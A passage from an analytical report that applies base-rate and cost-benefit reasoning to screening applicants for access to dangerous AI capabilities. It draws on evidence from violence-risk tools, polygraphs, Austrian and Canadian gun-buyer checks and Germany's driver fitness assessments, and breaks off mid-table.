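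Mossman's own, more practical doubt was that violence tools might change little about what clinicians do. A test might divide patients into one group with a 50% risk of serious violence and another with a 10% risk, but most clinicians would take careful precautions with both. A test is useful only if people with different results should be treated differently, and the same is true of screening for AI access.

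### When are wrongful refusals worth it?

Let H be the expected harm averted by refusing one attacker, and B the benefit lost by refusing one harmless user. Refusing a group with *a* attackers and *h* harmless people averts *a* × H of harm and loses *h* × B of benefit. Refusal does more good than harm when

H/B > *h*/*a*.

The developer should refuse a group when H/B exceeds the group's number of harmless people per attacker. *Decision curve analysis revisited* gives the same rule for doctors, who should treat a patient when the expected gain from treating a real illness exceeds the expected loss from treating a healthy person.

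In the worked example, the flagged group has about 1,428 harmless people for each attacker, and the cleared group has 29,997. If H/B is below 1,428, the developer should admit everyone, including the flagged. If it is above 29,997, the developer should admit no one, because even the cleared group is too dangerous. The test changes the decision only when H/B is between those values, in which case the developer should admit the cleared and refuse the flagged.

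Doctors use this kind of window when deciding whether to order a test. In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) explain that a tuberculosis test is worth doing only when the probability of disease lies between two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, the doctor wouldn't treat even after a positive result, and above the upper one, the doctor would treat even after a negative result.

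The limits of the window come from the base rate and the test's accuracy. Before testing, there are 9,999 harmless applicants for each attacker. Attackers are seven times as likely as harmless applicants to be flagged (70% versus 10%), so the lower limit is 9,999 divided by seven. Attackers are one-third as likely to be cleared (30% versus 90%), so the upper limit is 9,999 multiplied by three.

Inside the window, even a test with a tiny PPV can do a lot of good. Suppose H/B is 9,999, so admitting everyone and refusing everyone are equally good. Refusing only the people the test flags then yields a net gain of about 60,000 B. A perfect test would yield about 100,000 B, so this one achieves about 60% of the possible improvement even though more than 99.9% of the people it flags are harmless.

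Testing applicants also takes time, which narrows the window. An assessment lasting two to three hours, like those in the Spanish hospital study, would take 200,000 to 300,000 hours for all the applicants. A short questionnaire would take much less time, but applicants could fake their answers more easily.

### The argument from catastrophic stakes

The best argument for screening, even when almost no applicant is dangerous, is that preventing a catastrophe justifies a great many wrongful refusals. If an attacker could start a pandemic, and a harmless user who was wrongly refused would lose only a somewhat better research assistant, a PPV of 0.07% might be good enough.

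Suppose, using invented values, that a harmless user loses $5,000 worth of benefit if refused, and that each life counts as $10 million. The test is then worth using if refusing one attacker saves between about 0.7 and 15 lives on average. An attacker with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills a million people would cause 10 deaths on average, which is within that range. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the average is 100 deaths, which is above that range, so the developer should refuse everyone.

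Larger stakes strengthen the case for refusing flagged applicants, but they also strengthen the case for refusing the cleared ones, who include three attackers. Someone who thinks that even one attacker with access is intolerable can't accept a test that misses three in ten. To defend screening, they would have to argue that the stakes are high enough to refuse the flagged group but low enough to admit the cleared one.

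If H/B is above 1,428 and the developer is determined to release the capability, using the test to stop seven attackers is better than stopping none. Supporters of screening could add that refusing everyone is unrealistic. The test would still be a second-best measure, and the developer should ask whether other safeguards would stop more attackers at a lower cost. Benefits also differ between users. Refusing a vaccine researcher might lead to deaths, so B could be much higher than $5,000 for that person, and the developer would then need stronger evidence to refuse access.

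Justifying refusal of the flagged applicants in the worked example also requires weighing the two kinds of error far more unequally than clinicians normally do. Whiting and colleagues considered thresholds from 5% to 35% when they found that OxMIV compared well with treating everyone or no one. Those thresholds correspond to treating a missed violent patient as roughly 2 to 19 times as bad as an unnecessary intervention. In the worked example, admitting a dangerous applicant would have to be more than 1,428 times as bad as refusing a harmless one.

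### What would change the result?

The table varies the test or the number of attackers and keeps everything else the same. Its last column gives the range of H/B in which the test changes the decision.

| Test and applicants | Harmless people flagged | Share of attackers missed | PPV | Useful range of H/B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 9,999 | 30% | 0.07% | 1,428 to 29,997 |
| OxMIV's accuracy in England (71% sensitivity, 66% specificity) | About 34,000 | 29% | 0.02% | About 4,800 to 22,800 |
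| Much better test (90% sensitivity, 99% specificity) | About 1,000 | 10% | 0.9% | About 110 to 99,000 |
| Main test, 100 attackers | 9,990 | 30% | 0.7% | About 140 to 3,000 |
| Main test, 1 attacker | About 10,000 | 30% | 0.007% | About 14,300 to 300,000 |

A better test widens the window in both directions. The test with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be useful for all but the most extreme plausible balances of harms, although more than 99% of the people it flagged would still be harmless. No violence tool described so far comes close to this accuracy. With OxMIV's measured accuracy in England, the window is much narrower, and the test would flag about a third of all applicants.

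H also depends on what attackers do after a refusal. If four out of five could get equally useful help elsewhere, for example from an open-weight model, H would fall by 80%. If B stayed the same, an H/B of 5,000 would become 1,000, and the developer should then admit even the flagged applicants. But harmless users can go elsewhere too, which reduces B. If both groups could do so equally easily, H/B would not change. Alternatives therefore weaken the case for screening mainly when attackers have better ones than harmless users do, perhaps because attackers are willing to use stolen accounts.

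A restriction can still be useful when alternatives exist. *Simulating the bounds of plausibility* (Keyes, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) modelled the effect of higher gun prices on homicide in New York City. Assuming that illegal gun ownership rose by 20% in response made little difference to the result. The simulation was about guns, so it provides little evidence about how easily AI users could switch models.

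### Testing only after a warning sign

A developer could instead test only people who have already given cause for concern, such as by repeatedly requesting weapon designs. Suppose 200 people show this warning sign, including all 10 attackers. The same test would flag 7 of the attackers and 19 of the 190 harmless people. The PPV would be 7 in 26, or about 27%, nearly 400 times as high as when the developer tests everyone.

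Most of this improvement comes from the warning sign, which raised the share of attackers among the people tested from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20. This assumes, very optimistically, that the sign picks out every attacker and almost no one else. If it picked out only five of the ten attackers, along with the same 190 harmless people, the other five would never be tested. The test would flag an average of 3.5 attackers, and the PPV would fall to about 16%.

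The example also assumes that the two stages err independently, so that the test is as accurate among the referred people as among applicants in general. This may well be false. An abrasive security researcher who likes to probe limits could trigger the warning sign and then fail the personality test for the same reason. If the test's specificity fell to 70% among the harmless people referred, it would flag 57 of them, and the PPV would drop to 11%. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* treats positive correlation between repeated tests as more plausible than independence, and recommends trying several levels of correlation when the real one is unknown. The second stage should use different evidence from the first because, as *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* points out, repeating the same test may repeat its mistakes.

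The refusal rule also applies to the referred group, which has about 2.7 harmless people for each attacker among those flagged and 57 among those cleared. If H/B is in the thousands, the developer should refuse all 200 people, whatever their test results. Someone who passes after a warning sign still has a 3 in 174 chance of being an attacker, about 170 times the average risk for all applicants. Restoring access because of a reassuring interview could therefore be a serious mistake. An assessment might still help investigators decide which cases to examine first, or show that someone needs help.

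The National Research Council reached a similar view of polygraphs. It advised agencies to use a positive result only together with other information and as a trigger for further investigation. It also noted that an independent screen before the polygraph would reduce the false-alarm problem by raising the base rate among those tested, but it found no research on this.

### Could screening deter attackers?

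If screening also deters attackers from applying, counting only the people it catches would understate its value. The National Research Council thought it likely that polygraph screening has some deterrent effect, but was struck by how little evidence there was on what produces it. Some agencies seemed to set their thresholds so that few people failed. In one set of 8,784 Defense Department examinations, only 3% of people gave significant responses or provided substantive information. A programme with such a lenient threshold might deter a potential spy, but most spies who took the test would pass.

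A polygraph may also deter people, or lead them to confess, because they believe it can expose a lie. Applicants may not believe that about a questionnaire, and a determined attacker could practise for it. Deterrence would probably work best on people only half committed to an attack.

The test may also discourage harmless people from applying. Suppose H/B is 5,000 and the test deters one of the ten attackers. Deterring 5% of the harmless applicants, or about 5,000 people, would cancel out that benefit. The Council worried that security agencies could similarly lose good recruits who feared a false positive.

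Staff may also trust a pass too much. The Council found a widespread belief among security officials that passing the polygraph "cleared" a person of suspicion. In the AI example, passing lowers the chance that someone is an attacker from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 30,000. If the developer then watched approved users less closely, the three remaining attackers could do more damage than they would have without the test. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) describes a 1983 study of suicide prediction in which more than half of the suicides occurred in the group the researcher had classed as low risk.

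### Why the true numbers are unknown

The best policy depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose a developer knew that H/B was 10,000. It should admit no one if 100 of the 100,000 applicants were attackers, use the test if 10 were, and admit everyone if only 1 was. Nobody currently knows which of these base rates is closest to the truth.

Past cases give only a rough guide to how many applicants would be dangerous. The National Research Council observed that base rates are never known in screening, though one can put loose bounds on them. It counted one major spy caught among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history, but other spies may have gone undetected. For AI, the rate would also depend on the capability offered and who applied. A tool that helped with weapons might attract people who would never apply to the FBI.

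Estimating H is harder still, because it combines the chance that an attack succeeds, the damage the attack would do, and the chance that refusing access would prevent it. In its discussion of spies, the National Research Council called the expected harm from each undetected spy or terrorist the hardest quantity to estimate. Many of the 139 Americans charged with spying between 1940 and 1994 were low-level staff who needed money and naively tried to sell secrets, but a few successful spies can do enormous damage. The damage done by attackers who use AI might vary just as widely, in which case the average would depend heavily on a few extreme cases.

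People also disagree about how to weigh the two kinds of error. De Rooij and colleagues report that calculations suggest treating for one form of tuberculosis when its probability exceeds about 2% to 3%, but most doctors say they would wait until it reached 20% to 50%, possibly because they mind causing harm through unnecessary treatment more than allowing harm by withholding it. In psychiatry the bias may go the other way. Roychowdhury and Adshead note that when staff fail to identify a violent patient, the mistake is visible and brings them hostile scrutiny, whereas a false alarm harms the patient. An AI company could face similar pressure, because the public would hear about an attack but not about the research that refused applicants never did.

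For such reasons, the National Research Council advised against basing polygraph policy on a numerical cost-benefit calculation. The refusal rule is more useful for testing an argument than for setting a precise cut-off, because to apply it, people who favour screening must say roughly what values of H, B and the base rate they are assuming. Running a screening programme might not supply those values. A developer might discover some attackers among the people it admitted, but it would rarely learn what the people it refused would have done with access.

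## What has psychological screening of gun owners achieved?

Some countries have screened gun buyers for decades, but their experience offers only thin evidence of what happens when a state refuses people something dangerous on psychological grounds. Gun killings fell after Austria introduced mental health checks in 1997, but the same law brought in other restrictions, and nobody has worked out how much the checks contributed. Canada's screening questionnaire had no clear effect on killings. In June 2025, a man killed ten people with guns he owned legally. The Austrian army had found him psychologically unfit, but he had passed the civilian test three months before the killings.

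### How countries screen gun buyers

Austria has one of the most direct systems. To own a pistol, most applicants need a psychologist's report on whether they tend to handle weapons carelessly or use them recklessly, especially under psychological stress. Until the recent reform, the permit lasted indefinitely, as the Austrian psychologists' association (BÖP) explained in *Periodische Überprüfung der waffenrechtlichen psychologischen Verlässlichkeit* (2024). The authorities reviewed owners every five years but could demand a new psychological report only if they saw clear signs of a problem. People with hunting licences didn't need a report.

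Other countries rely on different evidence. Patel, Leach-Kemon and colleagues (2022) compared the steps for buying a gun in 16 countries in *Firearm injury*. Germany's background check covers mental health and addiction for all applicants, but only those under 25 need a medical certificate of mental fitness. Japan requires a medical check from every applicant, but much of its procedure is character screening. A doctor must confirm that the applicant is mentally fit and has no history of drug abuse. Police then interview the applicant about why they need a gun, and look into their job, debts, links to organised crime and relationships with family, friends or neighbours.

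Canada began using a psychological questionnaire in 1994. It asks about past diagnoses associated with suicide or violence, so it depends heavily on applicants' honesty, though they also need two personal references. Langmann (2020), in *Effect of firearms legislation on suicide and homicide in Canada from 1981 to 2016*, describes a further safeguard that began in 2001. Every gun owner now needs a licence, and the authorities check licence holders daily for new criminal charges and court orders banning them from having weapons. This check is based on conduct and continues for as long as the person owns a gun.

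US federal law does not require gun buyers to take a psychological test. Since 1968, it has banned gun purchases by anyone whom a court or similar authority has committed to a psychiatric hospital or found dangerous or incompetent because of mental illness. The ban went largely unenforced until the 1990s, when Congress required licensed dealers to run background checks (Swanson, McGinty and colleagues, 2015, *Mental illness and reduction of gun violence and suicide*).

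The table gives figures from Patel and colleagues for these five countries and two others.

| Country | Psychological or medical step | Civilian guns per 100 people | Deaths from gun violence per 100,000 people, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Psychologist certifies mental fitness | 8.3 | 21.93 |
| United States | No examination | 120.5 | 3.96 |
| Canada | Check of mental health history | 30.0 | 0.47 |
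| Austria | Psychological test | 30.0 | 0.15 |
| Germany | Medical certificate for under-25s | 19.6 | 0.10 |
| United Kingdom | None listed; police interview at home | 4.6 | 0.04 |
| Japan | Medical confirmation and police interview | 0.3 | 0.02 |

Brazil requires a psychologist's certificate and has the highest death rate of the 16 countries, while the United Kingdom has one of the lowest without listing any such certificate. The countries also differ in crime, poverty and the supply of illegal guns, so this comparison doesn't show that certificates are useless. Japan's low death rate is also weak evidence for its medical check, since Japan has hardly any civilian guns.

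### The Graz attack

On 10 June 2025, a 21-year-old man shot dead nine teenagers and a teacher at his former school in Graz, Austria, and then killed himself. He used a shotgun and a Glock pistol. *Austria plans gun control measures after school shooting* (Rahn, 2025) reports that he owned both legally. At the time, any adult could buy a shotgun unless the authorities had banned them from owning weapons. To buy a Glock, a person had to be at least 21, have a permit and pass a psychological test.

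The army's assessment commission, which decides whether young men are fit for military service, had already found him psychologically unstable and declared him unfit. In March 2025 he passed the civilian test and used the result to buy a handgun. The gun authority didn't know about the army's finding. "Our system worked, but we had no legal basis to pass this on," an army spokesman said, as quoted in Vienna.at's *Weapon Despite Warning Signs*.

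Austrian law let the army share its psychological findings within the defence ministry's area of responsibility and with the person examined. The army could give them to other bodies only for that person's health care, and only with that person's written consent. The interior ministry confirmed that the gun authority could not lawfully have received the army's finding about him when it checked his reliability.

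Prosecutors later found no sign that anyone had helped him. According to Stol.it, his documents and devices showed that he had planned the attack in detail and had long been intensely interested in school shootings.

The civilian test was poorly suited to finding a deliberate attacker like him, because it assessed whether applicants were likely to be careless or reckless with a weapon, and someone planning a massacre may be neither. The format also made it easier for him to hide his intentions. BMI's *Erläuterungen* (2026), from Austria's interior ministry, describes the old assessment as a multiple-choice test that took about two hours in total. It didn't have to include a personal interview, so a determined applicant could control most of the evidence.

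### Would sharing the army's finding have stopped him?

If the gun authority had known about the finding, it would probably have examined his pistol application more closely. But he might still have bought the shotgun, for which he needed no permit, unless the authority had banned him from owning any weapons. Sharing the information could therefore have made the attack harder without preventing it.

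The case also doesn't show that the army's examination was the better test. Austria examines young men for military service every year, and presumably nearly all of those it finds psychologically unfit will never attack anyone. People remember this finding because of what he did afterwards. If the authorities used such findings to refuse guns, nearly all the refusals would be false positives. Those refusals may still be reasonable, because most people can do without a pistol.

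The army did have one advantage, though, because gun applicants want to look stable, whereas conscripts have much less to gain from it and some would be glad to fail. The army's finding therefore came from an assessment in which he wasn't trying to qualify for a gun. Routine sharing could weaken this advantage, because a young man who hoped to own a gun would then have a reason to hide his problems from the army as well.

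For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to a military file is probably a record of the applicant's past use of AI systems, especially from before the applicant had any reason to impress the developer.

### What Austria changed

Austria's parliament tightened the law in September 2025. The first stage took effect that November, according to Vienna.at's *Stricter Gun Laws*. Gun authorities can now ask for the army's assessment of an applicant and refuse a permit if the army found the applicant psychologically unfit. First-time buyers must also wait four weeks between buying a gun and receiving it, up from three days. The longer wait could help when a buyer is in a brief crisis, but it would probably have made little difference in Graz, where the attacker passed his test about three months before the attack and planned it in detail.

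The second stage, which the government scheduled for mid-2026, raised the minimum age to 25 for pistols and 21 for ordinary rifles and shotguns. According to Parlament Österreich's summary, buyers now also need a permit for those rifles and shotguns, a change directly relevant to Graz. First permits last five years, after which the owner has to pass another reliability check. VOL.AT's *Draft for Gun Law* describes a second psychological assessment at that point.

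The interior ministry also redesigned the assessment. Its notes on the draft rules describe a preliminary conversation, at least three tests or questionnaires, and then an interview about the applicant's history and reasons for wanting a gun. At least one test must measure cognitive performance or intelligence. A very good result in one part can't offset a clearly bad result in another. The process takes about four hours, and the fee rises from €236 to €678 before tax. Examiners must see applicants individually and in person, and new examiners need at least five years' experience as clinical psychologists plus special training. Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), the official law gazette, published the final rules in April 2026.

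An impulsive or disturbed applicant may find the interview harder to pass than a multiple-choice test. But someone planning an attack could still give a false reason for wanting the gun, such as sport shooting.

The reform also limits how often people can try again. Under the old law, as set out in JUSLINE's *§ 8 WaffG Verlässlichkeit*, an applicant who failed had to wait six months before the authority could use a new report, and faced a ten-year bar only after a third report. The new bar applies after a second failure within a year. If a test catches 70% of dangerous people, as in the earlier worked example, and each attempt is independent, a dangerous applicant has a 30% chance of passing on the first attempt, 51% within two attempts, and 66% within three. Real attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, particularly now that the authority tells the examiner about earlier results. Retries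 would also raise a dangerous applicant's chance of passing if an AI developer let refused applicants apply again, perhaps through another account.

The psychologists' association had asked for some of these changes a year before Graz. It wanted new assessments every five years, with an interview and checks for people who hide their symptoms. Its members would be paid for the extra work, and it also asked for higher fees, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong. Mental illness often begins in adulthood, and a single test can't detect one that starts ten years later. But reassessment after five years would not have helped in Graz.

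Hunters remain a large exception. Interior minister Gerhard Karner said the changes would have no practical effect on "well-trained and strictly tested" hunters and marksmen. *Jagd und Waffenrecht in Österreich* (Pertl and Schmollmüller, 2026) reports almost 140,000 hunters in Austria, which has about 380,000 registered gun owners. In September 2025 the Green politician Agnes Sirkka Prammer proposed requiring a psychological report from every gun owner, including hunters and people who already had guns. Her proposal in *gleiche Regeln für alle* (Prammer, 2025) would have excused hunters only where their province had rules at least as strict.

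In June 2026, a teacher shot and killed a woman at a school in the Upper Austrian town of Taufkirchen. Heute's *3 Schüsse in Kopf* (2026) reported that he had bought the pistol that spring. Two weeks later, Heute's *Bluttat in Schule* (2026) described the psychological test before the purchase as a remaining puzzle. The government had planned the new assessment for the middle of the year, so the case probably provides little evidence about whether the redesigned version works.

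### Does the Austrian test predict anything?

A basic evaluation would start with the pass rate, since a test that nearly everyone passes can stop very few dangerous people. It would also check whether people with worse results later misuse guns more often. The notes from Austria's interior ministry include neither a pass rate nor this kind of validation for the old test, although the country had relied on it for many years. In its impact assessment, *Änderung der 1. und 2. Waffengesetz-Durchführungsverordnung* (BMI, 2025), the ministry promises a procedure that reflects the state of the science, but doesn't estimate how much violence this will prevent.

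The new rules should at least produce better data. Examiners must send the ministry anonymous annual figures on how many people they assessed and with what results, and must cooperate with any evaluation. The ministry can also check samples of their reports. This information could show whether examiners follow the rules and whether some pass far more people than others. Testing whether the assessment predicts violence would require linking individual results to later behaviour, which anonymous totals don't allow.

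Even linked records would not show what people who failed would have done with a legal gun. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by comparing people who barely passed with people who barely failed. But serious gun crime by licensed owners is so rare that researchers would probably need many years of data.

### Gun killings after the Austrian and Canadian laws

The 1997 Austrian law introduced background checks, mental health checks and rules on safe storage. *Firearms and violence in Europe* (Krüsselmann, Aarten and colleagues, 2021) reviews two studies of its effects, one led by Kapusta and the other by König. Both teams tracked the gun homicide rate from 1985 and found a statistically significant fall after the law. Kapusta's team reported a fall of 9.9% for 1998 to 2005, and König's reported 9.6% for 1998 to 2008. These are probably yearly rates, because König's team also found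 that the share of homicides committed with guns fell from 9% to 2.6% over the decade, a much larger drop than 9.6% in total.

Gun homicides began to rise again after 2008, even though the law was still in force. König's team blamed the economic crisis and what they saw as its consequences, including an increase in gun licences. Both teams measured gun ownership by the number of licences, and they cautiously concluded that fewer guns meant fewer killings. Neither result shows that psychologists correctly identified the dangerous applicants.

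Langmann's Canadian study comes closer to testing a psychological screen, because it includes a separate estimate for 1994, when the questionnaire began. Langmann compared gun homicides with other homicides between 1981 and 2016. If the questionnaire had prevented gun homicides, they should have started to fall faster than other homicides after 1994. The yearly trend in gun homicides improved relative to other homicides by about 1% for male victims and about 2% for female victims, but both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

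The uncertainty is large, though. For male victims, the data are compatible with anything from a relative improvement of 3.8% a year to a worsening of 1.9%. An improvement of 3.8% a year would cut gun killings by about a third over a decade, so the result doesn't rule out a useful effect. Langmann acknowledges that gun deaths may be too rare for the method to detect a change.

The 1994 estimate also doesn't isolate the effect of the questionnaire. Canada already had storage rules, safety training and reference checks in three of the years before 1994, and universal licensing began in 2001, during the later period. Gang activity accounted for 52% of Canada's 266 gun homicides in 2017. Many of the people involved would presumably never apply for a licence, so even a perfect questionnaire could do little about them.

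### The Connecticut study

The best evidence on individuals comes from Connecticut, where researchers linked eight years of mental health, court and criminal records for 23,292 adults with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or major depression who had been hospitalized. Some could not legally buy a gun because a court had committed them or made a similar finding, while others had entered hospital voluntarily and kept their gun rights. In 2007 Connecticut began reporting disqualifying mental health records to the national database that dealers use for background checks, so the researchers could compare violent crime in the two groups before and after the change.

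Among people without disqualifying criminal records, the yearly risk of violent crime fell by 42% in the banned group (from 6.7% to 3.9%) and by 34% in the group that kept its gun rights (from 5.9% to 3.9%). The ban had been law since 1968, but the researchers found no benefit until the state began sharing its records. In Graz, too, one part of the state held relevant information that the gun authority never saw.

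Swanson and colleagues estimate that the reporting prevented about 14 violent crimes a year among the 1,118 people covered by the mental health ban. Subtracting the other group's fall in violent crime from the banned group's gives about 9. The banned group also started with a higher risk, so some of its larger fall may have happened without the reporting.

Even if the larger estimate is right, the overall effect was small. The researchers expected 612 violent crimes a year among all 15,524 people without disqualifying criminal records, so preventing 14 is a reduction of about 2%. (Swanson and colleagues report a 53% fall for the banned group and an overall effect below 0.5%, but neither figure matches their own rates and counts.) The ban covered only about 7% of these people. Since both groups ended up with the same risk, people the ban never covered committed roughly 93% of the remaining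 violent crimes.

People can escape such a ban in several ways. A young person in a first psychotic episode may have no record, and someone else may have been treated for years without a court ever committing them. In most states, even an emergency admission to hospital doesn't remove a person's gun rights unless a court formally commits them. Commitment practices also differ between states. In 2012, the share of readmissions to state psychiatric hospitals that were involuntary ranged from 26% to 100% by state, so two equally dangerous patients could have different gun rights because of where they lived. The ban also applies to people who are no more dangerous than anyone else, sometimes many years after they have recovered.

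The study found no benefit among people whose criminal records already barred them from buying guns. They were more likely than others to commit another violent crime, so the ban did cover a riskier group, but any of them who wanted a gun could buy one privately or illegally. People refused access to an AI model can similarly get around a ban by using open-weight models.

The number of mental health records in the national database grew from 300,000 in 2007 to about 3 million by the end of 2013. More than 99% of these records have never led to a refused sale. The ban may have deterred some of the people listed, but many probably never tried to buy a gun, so the number of records is a poor measure of how much violence the system prevents.

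Swanson and colleagues instead support restricting guns for a limited time after specific behaviour. Their examples include a conviction for a violent misdemeanour, a domestic violence restraining order, and two or more drink- or drug-driving convictions within five years. They expect these criteria to identify dangerous people more reliably than a record of past psychiatric commitment. The restrictions would also cover people with no diagnosis, who commit most violence. Serious mental illness alone accounted for only about 4% of violence in a large US survey they cite.

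### Why no study isolates the psychological test

Governments usually pass gun laws as packages, often after a massacre, when there is political support for several changes. Canada's 1991 law followed a mass killing at an engineering school in Montreal, and Austria's latest reform followed the shooting in Graz. If deaths fall afterwards, researchers can't easily tell which part of the package was responsible. Patel and colleagues cite a review of 130 studies in ten countries, which found that gun deaths fell in some places after governments introduced several restrictions together. They suggest that lawmakers may have to accept not knowing which measure works best.

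A psychological test is also an obstacle to buying a gun. Someone who has to pay €678 and spend four hours with a psychologist may decide not to buy one. If enough people are put off, there will be fewer guns in homes and perhaps fewer deaths, even if the test is no better than chance at identifying dangerous people. A fall in killings would therefore not prove that the test is accurate.

Other European evidence suggests that the number of guns matters. Krüsselmann and colleagues describe a Norwegian study of four gun laws, whose measures included tests for hunters, police permission to buy shotguns, and safe storage. Only the last law, which removed military weapons from the homes of national guards in 2003, preceded a significant fall (64%) in gun homicides of men. The Norwegian researchers urged caution about this result, because the law affected a small group and attitudes to gun safety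 may also have changed. None of the four laws required psychological testing, but the result shows how a policy can work without identifying anyone as dangerous.

Data from Austria are unlikely to settle the question soon. The country's death rate from gun violence implies only about 14 deaths a year in a population of roughly nine million, so a single attack like the one in Graz can change the annual total substantially. The second stage of the reform also combines the new assessment with higher age limits and permits for rifles and shotguns, which makes the assessment's own effect hard to isolate. Even the effect on gun ownership is unclear. *Trotz Verschärfungen* (Knauth, 2026) reports that registered guns rose by about 42,000 and owners by about 5,000 in the year to September 2026. In *Mehr registrierte Waffen oder tatsächlich mehr Waffen?* (APA-OTS, 2026), a shooters' group replies that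 some newly registered guns have been in private hands for decades and appear in the figures only because the law now requires owners to register them. That could explain much of the rise in guns, though the group has an obvious interest in making this argument.

### Effects on suicide and homicide

Screening gun owners for mental health problems makes more sense for preventing suicide than for preventing violence against others. Suicides accounted for 61% of US gun deaths in 2010. Swanson and colleagues cite estimates that mental disorders account for 47% to 74% of suicides, compared with the 4% of violence they attribute to serious mental illness alone. A suicidal crisis may also pass, so delaying access to a gun can save a life even if nobody has predicted who is at risk. One US study found that background checks and waiting periods reduced suicide among older people.

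Researchers dispute whether people without access to guns switch to another method of suicide. When a Swiss army reform halved the number of guns in reservists' homes, suicides fell and stayed lower, and researchers estimated that only about one in five of the prevented gun suicides led to a suicide by other means. In Canada, Langmann found no overall benefit for men after the 1994 questionnaire. Among men aged 45 and over, gun suicides fell relative to hangings, and Langmann suggests that hanging replaced guns. But gun suicides would also have fallen relative to hangings if hangings had risen for an unrelated reason. Among men aged 45 to 59, the trend in gun suicides changed by less than 1% a year after 1994, while the trend in hangings rose by about 3% a year. Langmann also found no fall in gun suicides relative to methods other than hanging, and accepts that something other than the law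 may explain the shift.

An AI developer can learn little about preventing attacks from the results on suicide, because the dangerous capabilities at issue mainly threaten people other than the user. The homicide studies are more relevant, but most of the killings in them are domestic, criminal or impulsive. A four-week wait might stop someone who wants a gun during a violent argument, but someone who spends months preparing a biological weapon could apply for access a month earlier.

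## What has testing drivers' fitness achieved?

Driver testing should be easier to evaluate than gun screening, because traffic offences and crashes are common and the police record many of them. Even so, the results are mixed. Germany examines drivers after serious misconduct and fails nearly four in ten, but nobody knows how those people would have behaved with a licence. Other countries test everyone above a certain age, and most studies of these programmes have found little or no benefit. Japan's test reduced collisions, but injuries among older pedestrians and cyclists rose.

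### How Germany's MPU works

Germany has no age-related tests for ordinary drivers, so the authorities look at a driver's fitness only when they have a reason to doubt it. *Fahrtauglichkeitsprüfungen in ausgewählten europäischen Ländern* (2025), a paper from the German parliament's research service, lists alcohol and drug problems, criminal offences, and physical or mental impairments among the possible reasons. The licensing authority can then order a medical-psychological assessment (MPU) at an officially recognised centre.

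Most people who are ordered to take an MPU have done something to prompt it. *Legalbewährung verkehrsauffälliger Kraftfahrer nach Neuerteilung der Fahrerlaubnis* (Kühne and Hundertmark, 2016), a study for the federal road institute, gives the usual triggers: a first drink-driving offence with a blood alcohol level of at least 0.16%, a repeat alcohol offence, drug use, or a long list of traffic violations. It also mentions a cyclist, stopped by police with a level of 0.17%, who lost his driving licence after ignoring the order to take an MPU. A court upheld the decision. Another note by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages confirms that doubts about a person's drinking can arise outside traffic, and that the authority may treat a missing report as a sign of unfitness.

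The examiners start with the driver's file, which the authority sends them with a specific question, such as whether the driver is likely to drive drunk again. German rules limit them to assessing traits and behaviour that matter for driving. An AI developer could hardly ask such a narrow question about an applicant who had never done anything wrong.

A doctor then looks for illness and for signs of continued drinking or drug use. Laboratory tests can include one for phosphatidylethanol, which forms in the blood after someone drinks alcohol and stays detectable for weeks. This test can reveal that a driver who claims to have stopped drinking has not.

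Computer tests of attention and reaction speed come next. *Advice for Elderly Drivers in a German Memory Clinic* (Spannhorst, Toepper and colleagues, 2016) names the Vienna Test System as one approved set. In one of its tests, drivers respond to lights and sounds that come faster or slower depending on how well the drivers keep up. In another, they briefly see a traffic scene and report whether it contained pedestrians, vehicles, signs or traffic lights.

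Drivers tested in Germany normally have to reach the 16th percentile on every test. About 15% of the reference population falls below that line on any single test, so someone who took five unrelated tests would have about a 56% chance of failing at least one. Real tests overlap, so the true figure is lower, but the rule would still fail many ordinary drivers if it applied to everyone. Some people with poor scores can compensate, for instance by keeping a longer distance from the car in front. VGH München's *Beschluss v. 02.09.2025* (2025), a Bavarian appeal court ruling about a driver on long-term medication, therefore treats an observed drive as a possible further step after the performance tests.

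For drivers with a record of drinking, drugs or repeated violations, the interview with a psychologist is probably the hardest part. They have to explain what they did, why, and what has changed since. ADAC, Germany's largest motoring club, tells them to prepare by working through their own history rather than memorising answers. Some presumably memorise answers anyway, but the psychologist can compare their story with the file and the laboratory results.

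The examiners can find the driver fit, unfit, or likely to become fit after a rehabilitation course. The authority makes the final decision but seldom departs from a positive report. Kühne and Hundertmark cite figures from 1989 showing that, among drivers with too many penalty points, authorities relicensed 97% of those who passed. Drivers who complete a recommended course normally get their licence back without a second MPU. Drivers who fail the MPU can apply again later.

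Several neighbouring countries also examine drivers after misconduct. In France, drivers with a licence suspension of six months or more need a psychometric test as well as a medical report. Austria has a close equivalent of the MPU.

### Who passes?

German centres carried out 70,135 assessments in 2025, according to Knauth's *Weniger MPU in Deutschland* (2026). Examiners found 58% of the people fit and 38% unfit, and recommended a course for about 4%. Autohaus' *70.135 MPU-Begutachtungen* (2026) reports that the number of assessments fell for the fourth year in a row. *Begutachtung der Fahreignung 2021*, from the federal road institute BASt, gives the 2021 results by reason for referral.

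| Reason for assessment, 2021 | Assessments | Fit | Course recommended | Unfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First alcohol offence | 22,594 | 53.5% | 8.0% | 38.5% |
| Repeated alcohol offences | 7,607 | 46.7% | 5.7% | 47.6% |
| Drugs or medicines | 27,513 | 59.0% | 5.2% | 35.9% |
| Traffic violations | 14,624 | 59.3% | 0.1% | 40.6% |
| Other criminal offences | 3,246 | 58.6% | 0.2% | 41.2% |
| Licence before the minimum age | 3,848 | 94.2% | None | 5.8% |
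| All reasons | 90,863 | 57.4% | 4.4% | 38.2% |

Of these groups, repeat alcohol offenders failed most often. But 94% of the people who wanted a licence before the normal minimum age passed, and most of them had presumably done nothing wrong. The failure rate depends heavily on who takes the assessment and why, so the 38% figure can't be used to estimate how many AI applicants would fail a similar one.

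The figures also count assessments, not people. Someone who fails twice and then passes appears three times, so the share of people who never pass is probably below 38%. The mix of cases has also changed, with drugs and medicines falling from about 35% of assessments in 2021 to about 21% in 2025.

### What did relicensed drivers do next?

Kühne and Hundertmark used the national traffic register to follow 132,102 people who had regained a licence in 2006 or 2007, tracking each for three years.

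| Why the driver had lost the licence | People | New offence with penalty points | Lost the licence again |
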